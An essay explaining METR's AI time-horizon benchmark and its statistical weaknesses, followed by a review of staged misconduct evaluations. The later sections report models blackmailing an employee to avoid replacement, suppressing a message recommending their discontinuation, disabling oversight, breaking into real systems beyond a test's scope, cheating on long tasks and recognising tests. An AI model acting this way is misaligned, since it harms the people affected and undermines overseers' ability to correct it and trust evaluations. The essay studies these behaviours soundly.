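METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours, and a program can score all of them.

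METR first times how long people take to do each task. It pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would the ordinary mean. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt a task. For 29% of tasks, METR has no usable timing and relies on an expert's estimate.

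METR then gives the model a scaffold and runs it six times on every task, recording each run as a pass or a fail. (A METR research note from March 2026 gives the typical number as eight.) To these results it fits a curve:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task and *p* is the predicted success rate. The fitting procedure chooses the slope *β*, which controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, which is the 50% time horizon because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The curve depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so using it means assuming that going from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

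To get a confidence interval, METR resamples its results in groups, as Qiu did with maths templates. It draws at random from about 80 families of similar tasks, so that some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs on each task, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. But the method treats the human times as exact.

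The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of many models' horizons, plotted against their release dates. The doubling time is the number of days it takes for the horizon on this line to double.

### What a two-hour horizon means

In METR's original measurements, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This refers to how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work on its own, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the horizon does not mean it has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

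If each task had really been a coin toss, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks, but they did on about two-thirds. Across the data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same result for 83% of combinations of model and task, whereas METR's curve would imply about 60% if runs were independent. As with the failures in *Humanity's First Exam*, most of the chance comes from which task the model gets. Someone with a particular two-hour job learns little from the horizon about whether GPT-5 can do it, but can learn a lot from having GPT-5 try it once.

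The human times also come from people who were new to the material. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and someone who already knew the project would be faster. The horizon applies only to work like METR's tasks. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, says that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.

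A 50% success rate is too low for most delegated work, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which the same curve gives as

$$t_{80} = h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes. Both figures come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not separate measurements. Kwa points out that better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

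### Why the intervals grew so wide

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She says she does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

The interval is wide largely because the curve is shallow. With horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, *β* is about 0.6, and doubling the task length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to 40%. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If they were independent, a success rate of 50% on them would have a standard error of nine percentage points, so a chance error of that size could nearly double or halve the estimated horizon.

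The suite was also running out of tasks the model couldn't do. It had 19 software tasks estimated at over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. When resampling leaves out most of the tasks a model fails, the curve reaches 50% only at lengths nobody has tested. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task.

Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) showed that the estimate also depended on short tasks. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make it shallower, and it then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures lets the curve steepen, which shortens the horizon.

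Other defensible choices changed the result. Leaving out the tasks METR had published cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those problems. Across a range of reasonable curves, the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest.

The human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to be there partly because someone overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction would lower the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although Barry can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Nearly all of these changes lower the estimated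 horizons, and the results stay inside the published interval only because it is so wide.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Cheating is also a problem on long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

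### Two revisions in early 2026

METR had already added 73 tasks to the suite that January, removed 15 and altered 53, which took the total from 170 to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). The table shows how this changed some models' horizons, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
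| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Most of the new estimates fall inside the old intervals, so the intervals were dependable, but the point estimates were much less so. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from about two hours to about three and a half, although the model had not changed.

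Adding more long tasks made METR's time-horizon estimates for strong models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper confidence limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

The trend also steepened, because the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 (95% interval 107 to 161), which raised the estimated growth in horizons from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. It had no strict rule for selecting tasks, so trends measured on different suites need not match exactly.

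The other revision, in March, corrected a mistake in METR's software, which had penalized steep slopes and so made every fitted curve a little too shallow. A shallower curve crosses 50% at longer tasks for strong models, an effect that the careless failures of Opus 4.6 also had, and at shorter tasks for weak models. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. According to Metavert, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The doubling time since 2023 barely changed and was about 129 days in October, although METR had also added several models by then.

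### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A trend can be more reliable than the points it runs through. If METR's human times are all too long by a factor *k*, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and

$$\log_2(k\,h) = \log_2 k + \log_2 h$$

The error adds the same amount to every point on the logarithmic chart, so the line moves up but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same.

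*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis posted on LessWrong, estimates how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the horizons and the trend. A systematic timing error as large as the typical spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5's horizon of three and a half hours could then be anywhere from one and a half to eight hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raises horizons by 28% to 47%. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

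The published intervals don't account for a bias shared by all the human timings. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in those timings widened the intervals by only 14%, but that calculation allows only for random errors.

Even a factor of 2.3 is tolerable in a forecast. It amounts to 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, it changes the date at which models reach a given level by about five months. The same factor could matter much more to a company deciding whether to hand a particular kind of work to a model.

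Errors that grow with task length do affect the slope. If the recorded time is proportional to the true time raised to the power *γ*, then

$$\text{recorded doubling time} = \frac{\text{true doubling time}}{\gamma}$$

The effect is small over a wide enough range of task lengths. Suppose that METR's times are right for the shortest tasks but gradually become too long, until they are 2.3 times too long for tasks 10,000 times as long. Then *γ* is about 1.09, and the recorded doubling time is only 8% too short. Kwa makes a similar argument for the long-run trend, since the task lengths in METR's original study spanned a factor of roughly 10,000.

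The argument is weaker for recent changes in speed. Suppose recorded horizons rise from one hour to 12 hours in a year, doubling every 3.3 months. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks are twice the true values, and its times for one-hour tasks are right, the true rise is from one hour to six, a doubling every 4.6 months. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so an error confined to them could create a false acceleration in 2025 or hide a real one.

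ErnestScribbler identified another bias that could change the slope but lacked the data to test it. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an average professional would need, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

A shared error also fails to cancel if it grows with a model's release date. AI companies train heavily on tasks that a program can score, and if they do more of this each year, scores on METR's tasks will increasingly overstate how good newer models are at other work. The trend line would then be too steep, even if the human times were perfect. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but a critic quoted in Transformer says these benchmarks share many of the same faults, including guessed human times and developers who train for the tests. This is a fair objection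 to treating those trends as independent confirmation, but it doesn't show how much of the measured growth comes from such training.

The choice of curve matters less, because many different curves fit the relation between task length and success and still produce an exponential trend, as a commenter noted on *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025. Another commenter concluded from the interval for Opus 4.5, then 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, that there was too little data for any reliable conclusion. That is true of Opus 4.5's horizon, but not of the growth across many models, which covers several orders of magnitude.

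### Is each doubling the same size?

A steady doubling time suggests steady progress only if each doubling is an equally big step. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by directly estimating how hard each task is for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take.

One analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI models used a method from the theory of school examinations. The method gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, chosen so that the gap between the two predicts whether the model passes the task. A flexible curve then shows how difficulty depends on how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose roughly in line with METR's assumption over most of the range, but on average it hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks.

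Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise from GPT-4's few minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hour took less improvement than the chart suggests. The flat stretch may also help explain why the horizon estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 changed so much in the January revision, because a small change in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way where difficulty hardly changes with length.

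Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by fitting it to some families of tasks and predicting results on the rest. It did better than METR's type of curve on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest models, the two curves nearly coincide, so this correction barely changes recent horizons.

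Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their ability estimates, rescaled to fit METR's scale, and the result almost exactly matched METR's chart. So the chart seems to be a good record of how ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but on their ability scale the same progress is close to a straight line and becomes exponential only when converted to human time. Whether AI is improving exponentially depends partly on the unit used to measure it.

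### The November 2026 update

By the autumn of 2026, METR's task suite was too easy to measure the best models well. METR responded with a new set of tasks, many of which would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

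The update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. A crude check gives a similar figure of 4.2 months. Horizons were about one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months. The two horizons come from different tasks, so close agreement between the estimates would be partly luck, but a doubling time of around four months looks well supported for work of this kind.

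Results were weaker where success depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour horizon doesn't apply to these tasks, which include important parts of research such as deciding what to work on next.

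Companies' records of their own work support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal tasks. To extend the chart, Naam converts models' scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR-style horizons. At 80% success, this gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. The companies' figures imply horizons of 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, 133 and 177 times shorter.

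Much of that gap comes from the conversion rather than METR's measurements. METR's figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success, so its 80% horizon must be shorter. In earlier measurements, the 50% horizon was roughly four to ten times the 80% horizon. If that still holds, METR's 80% horizon is about three to seven hours, which is 13 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length. If agents can't do a fifth of a company's tasks because they lack permissions or background information, their success rate will never reach 80%, however short the tasks are. The difference is smaller at 50%. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, perhaps a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Naam is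 right that nobody should read METR's horizons as the length of job an agent can take over in an office, and METR gives the same warning.

### Extending the line

METR counts one working month as 167 hours. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, models would need 2.6 more doublings to reach that horizon. They would reach it in about September 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in the middle of 2028 if each takes seven months, the doubling time in METR's first study. The extrapolation in that study gave 2030.

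All of these dates assume a straight line on the logarithmic chart. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's data, and all four fitted about equally well. Their curves were similar for past dates but gave very different forecasts, so measuring the horizons of existing AI models more precisely would narrow the choice of curve only a little.

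The relation between human time and difficulty may also change. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than a day should follow the pattern found so far. If difficulty levels off again, as it did for tasks of two to 30 minutes, horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in the models. If difficulty increases more steeply, horizons could stall while the models keep improving at the same rate.

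Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to use the trend line to predict even a few months ahead. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR's November result of up to 27 hours is close to her first forecast. That doesn't prove the later forecast wrong, because the new tasks are harder to compare with the old ones than the shared unit suggests. But the 12-hour estimate had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was weak grounds for a fourfold revision.

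The time one person needs to finish a task may not be a useful measure of difficulty for much longer tasks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the last, but Cotra argues that a team would normally split a month-long software project into parts. METR already counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task. If most month-long projects are collections of shorter jobs, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to complete projects of any length by dividing them up. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. Cunningham has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need instead.

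Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, a person who works entirely alone, or both. As of January 2026, none of METR's tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person, so its data provided no evidence on this question.

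## Rates of misconduct in staged scenarios

METR's time horizons measure what models can do. A company that gives a model access to its email and files also needs to know what the model might do with them without being asked. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability, the ability to perform an act, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. For example, a model may write a convincing threat when asked but never write one otherwise.

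Researchers measure a model's propensity for misconduct by staging situations that invite it and counting how often the model misbehaves. The resulting percentage looks like a benchmark score but is much harder to generalize beyond the test.

### A blackmail scenario

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025), Lynch and colleagues tested 16 major models in staged crises at an invented company. In one scenario, a model handling the company's email could learn that the company planned to replace it and that an employee was having an affair with a colleague. Some models blackmailed the employee without being told to. Misconduct was more common when a model faced replacement or when its goals conflicted with the company's. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues later found the same pattern in their own scenarios (*Propensity Inference*, 2026).

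Suppose a model blackmails an employee in 60 of 100 runs of a staged scenario. The 95% Wilson interval is 50% to 69%, and the same rate over 1,000 runs would narrow it to 57% to 63%. Such results are good evidence of how often the model blackmails the employee in this scenario, with this wording and these tools.

The claim that the model "tends to blackmail people" is about situations in general, but the study would have sampled only one. As with Qiu's programming tasks from a single code repository, more runs of one scenario can't show how much results vary between scenarios. The scenario's details also don't come from data on what happens in offices, where an email assistant will seldom find both proof of an affair and news of its own replacement.

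A scenario like this is still worth running. If a developer has trained a model not to harm people, one clear case of blackmail shows that the training can fail, and the developer can look for the cause before the model has more power. For this purpose, Järviniemi and colleagues accept scenarios designed to produce misconduct. Lynch and colleagues also warned that their measurements might understate how common such behaviour would be in reality, because the setting was artificial. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

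The critics mainly object to using such cases to draw conclusions about what models want. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compare this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Several teams reported remarkable successes. Then Herb Terrace, who had hoped for the same from a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every session and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

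The instructions in a staged scenario can also prompt a model to misbehave. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which another team told a model to achieve its goal and said that nothing else mattered. A model that then disabled an oversight mechanism may have been scheming or following its instructions. Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions that could separate such explanations, and say they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

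The blackmail scenario has similar weaknesses. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that the scenario left the model no other way to preserve its goal, so blackmail might reflect problem-solving rather than a wish to survive. Some models justified their actions by their value to the organisation. Role-play is another possible explanation. The blackmail is harmful under any of these explanations, but they predict different behaviour in other settings. A model that wants to survive might resist replacement in many ways, while a model playing a part might resist only in a similarly dramatic scene.

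### How the wording changes the rate

Järviniemi and colleagues, also mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, designed their study partly to address these criticisms. They published their plan in advance, built 11 scenarios, and varied 12 features of each independently, such as whether the model faced a threat or had instructions to act on its own. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. Most of the misconduct was milder than blackmail. In one scenario, for instance, the model chose which messages a chief executive saw and could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the model.

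They analysed changes in the odds of misconduct, where the odds are the probability *p* that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{\,b + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{12}}$$

Here *b* is the baseline for a particular model and scenario, and each *c* is the effect of one feature. Adding a feature multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%.

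A rate of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5. If the scene has three features that each double the odds, removing all three reduces the odds to about 0.19 and the rate to 16%. Each rate would be correct for its version of the scene, but neither would be the model's overall rate of misconduct.

The largest effects in the study came from giving the model a goal, setting its goals against people's, telling it to act independently or to consult someone, and telling it not to do things people would disapprove of. A stated goal or a goal conflict increased misconduct in 92% of the model-scenario combinations where it had a clear effect. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. Adding material irrelevant to the misconduct increased it for Anthropic's models, reduced it for Meta's and made almost no difference for Google's, so the amount of background text in a scene could affect which developer's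 models look worse.

Whether the misconduct would work made little difference to how often models misbehaved. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not calculating how to get their way, since a model doing so should misbehave more when misbehaving would succeed. The evidence is weak because the scenes conveyed whether misconduct would work more subtly than they conveyed threats and conflicts, and the models may have missed it.

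With so many runs, chance variation in individual answers barely affects the overall results. The main limit is that there were only 11 scenarios, some of them variations on others. The definition of misconduct can also mislead. In one scenario, a user asks for an email opposing an urgent decision about buying computer chips, and a model is counted as misbehaving if it doesn't send the email. The Claude 4.5 models almost never failed to send it unless the scenario contained a conflict of goals. But Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification, which is sensible when instructions conflict.

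Revising a scenario until it produces misconduct can also inflate the measured rate. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misconduct in early versions of their scenarios, so they revised them until some appeared. Suppose a team tries 50 versions of a scenario, runs each 20 times, and the true rate is 2% in all of them. There is a 95% chance that at least one version will produce misconduct in two or more runs, an apparent rate of 10% or higher. If the team keeps that version, removes the threat of replacement and runs it again, the rate will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, and the threat will seem to have caused the misconduct.

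To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. This makes their comparisons between features more trustworthy without making the scenarios typical of real use. They say it is unclear how well their results carry over to more natural settings.

### When a model recognises the test

A test can predict behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. If the model sometimes recognises the test, the measured rate is a mixture:

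$$\text{test rate} = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

Here *r* is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, *a* is its rate of misconduct in those runs, and *b* is its rate in the others. If the model doesn't mistake real use for a test, *b* is the rate to expect in real use. Suppose it recognises the test in 80% of runs and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest. Its test rate is then 2%, a fifth of its rate in use, and adding runs only makes the estimate of that 2% more precise. If the next model recognises the test in 95% of runs and is otherwise identical, its test rate is 0.5%, a quarter of the first model's, although its rate in use is still 10%.

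There is no single figure for how often models recognise tests, because researchers measure recognition in different ways. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. At each model's best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7, which means the classifier scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen real-use prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All six models therefore contain information that helps distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but this doesn't show that they use it when deciding what to do.

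Another way to measure test recognition is to look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tests, and treats the count as a lower bound because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Among the models whose reasoning Järviniemi and colleagues could read, the newest Claude models commented on being tested most often. A conflict of goals made such comments more likely, so a feature that provokes misconduct can also reveal that the scenario is a test. As Ulurmak and Kurban argue, a claim about test recognition needs to state its conditions, denominator and scoring method.

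Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Changing the model's awareness directly is a better way to check than comparing runs in which it mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, since those runs may differ in other ways. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less inclined to say it was in a test. This made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently.

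These results are compatible because the effect may depend on the model and the scenario. An evaluator therefore can't use a standard adjustment to correct a misconduct rate for test recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

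A model could also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that believes its targets are simulated has less reason to hold back, so tests can overstate misconduct in real use as well as understate it.

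The UK AI Security Institute gave a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. These runs avoid one objection to staged scenarios because their consequences were real. But the rate of 21%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 11% to 35%, applies to a hacking task with the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Like the blackmail figures, it isn't a general rate of misconduct, and it can't show whether newer models blackmail more or less than older ones.

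### No cases in a thousand runs

For many models and scenarios, the result is no misconduct at all. Järviniemi and colleagues often saw none even after revising their scenarios. A rate of zero is reassuring only up to a point. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

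$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 runs produce no cases of misconduct, the upper limit on the rate is 0.3%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce 30,000 cases. To lower the limit to one expected case in ten million uses, a team would need about 30 million runs with no cases.

The limit depends on three assumptions, and the first is that the runs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 50 scenarios with 20 runs each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. By the design-effect formula from survey statistics, the 1,000 runs then provide about as much information as 95 independent runs. The upper limit becomes roughly 3%, or 300,000 cases in ten million uses.

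The upper limit also holds only if the scorer catches every case of misconduct. Researchers often use another language model to decide whether misconduct occurred. If that model misses half of the cases, the upper limit doubles.

The most important assumption behind the 3/*n* rule is that the test runs are a random sample of the situations the model will meet in use. The true rate can be far above the rule's limit if real users create situations that the test lacks, or if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. The true rate may be far below the limit if the test consists of scenes built to provoke misconduct.

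The rate of an incident depends heavily on which transcripts are counted, as Anthropic's search for incidents like the four break-ins shows. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After discovering a fourth in transcripts that the first scan had missed, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which makes the rate one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because the wider search included many transcripts that offered little opportunity for such an incident. All four incidents also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so even the first rate isn't based on independent events.

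### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Nobody can test a model as often as the public will use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information out of a small test. A model's answers vary between runs, so a query that got a safe answer once may still have, say, a 1% chance of getting a harmful one. The researchers estimate this probability for each query by sampling many answers or by reading the model's probabilities for a particular output.

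Most of the danger usually comes from the few riskiest queries, so the method forecasts how risky the worst query will be in a larger set. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* reaches. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, for large enough *n*,

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants. The method estimates them from the ten riskiest queries in the test and then extends the curve. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, suppose the riskiest one in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing the harmful behaviour and the riskiest one in 1,000 has a 1% chance. On a logarithmic scale with base 10, these are 3 and 2 steps below certainty. The distance has shrunk by a third, and under the formula it shrinks by a third again for each further tenfold increase.

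| Riskiest query in | Chance of the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all their combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

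With a margin as wide as a factor of ten, a forecast risk of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, and about one forecast in seven was off by more than that. But the forecast does estimate how the risk grows, while zero cases in 900 runs would give only an upper limit.

In the same study, Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions developers use to give a model a role, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, for example power-seeking or self-preserving. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by five percentage points on average. When no prompt in the small test had pushed that probability above 50%, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. These cases matter most because the small test showed no sign of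 the problem. Forecasts of the share of prompts that would lead the model to choose the misaligned answer were typically off by a factor of about 11.

Choosing an answer from a list differs from blackmailing someone, and Jones and colleagues warn that the answers may not reflect behaviour on open-ended tasks. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as their tests and had up to 500,000 queries, while popular models receive billions. They also drew the test and "deployment" queries from the same source. The results therefore show that forecasts can be accurate when deployment is larger than testing, but not whether they remain accurate when users ask for different things or when the model can tell testing from deployment.

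Small risks can also add up even when no single query is dangerous. If each of ten million queries has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm is over 99.99%.

### Grading the evidence

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review of the evidence on loss of control, where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. The review covers 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including self-preservation, strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three reviewers graded each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. The grades were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient".

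Overall, Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. None of the 19 studies received a "reasonable" grade for how well its results would hold outside the experiment.

The blackmail study received different grades for different claims. It got "reasonable" for measuring the right thing as evidence that models can act as agents, but "proceed with caution" on all three criteria as evidence of self-preservation or strategic deception. This fits the criticisms above, because the transcripts clearly show models carrying out a plan but don't establish why.

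The grades depend on judgement. Uuk and colleagues estimated how stricter and more generous reviewers might have scored the same studies. Six of the eight properties would be "speculative" under strict scoring, compared with one under the published scoring. Generous scoring would raise agency and strategic deception to "highly plausible". It would also reverse the published verdict of "weakly implausible" for situational awareness, which includes the ability to recognise a test. The studies cover only models released up to mid-2025, so this verdict is a poor guide to the newer models that comment on being tested.

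Better studies may not fully solve the problem. Uuk and colleagues note that a realistic enough test of the most dangerous properties might be irresponsible to run. The evidence is then weak partly because researchers are being cautious, so its weakness does not indicate low risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely, partly because severe, pervasive misalignment would probably have shown up in earlier models, in experiments with deliberately bad training or in the company's alignment assessment. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

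METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the publication process.

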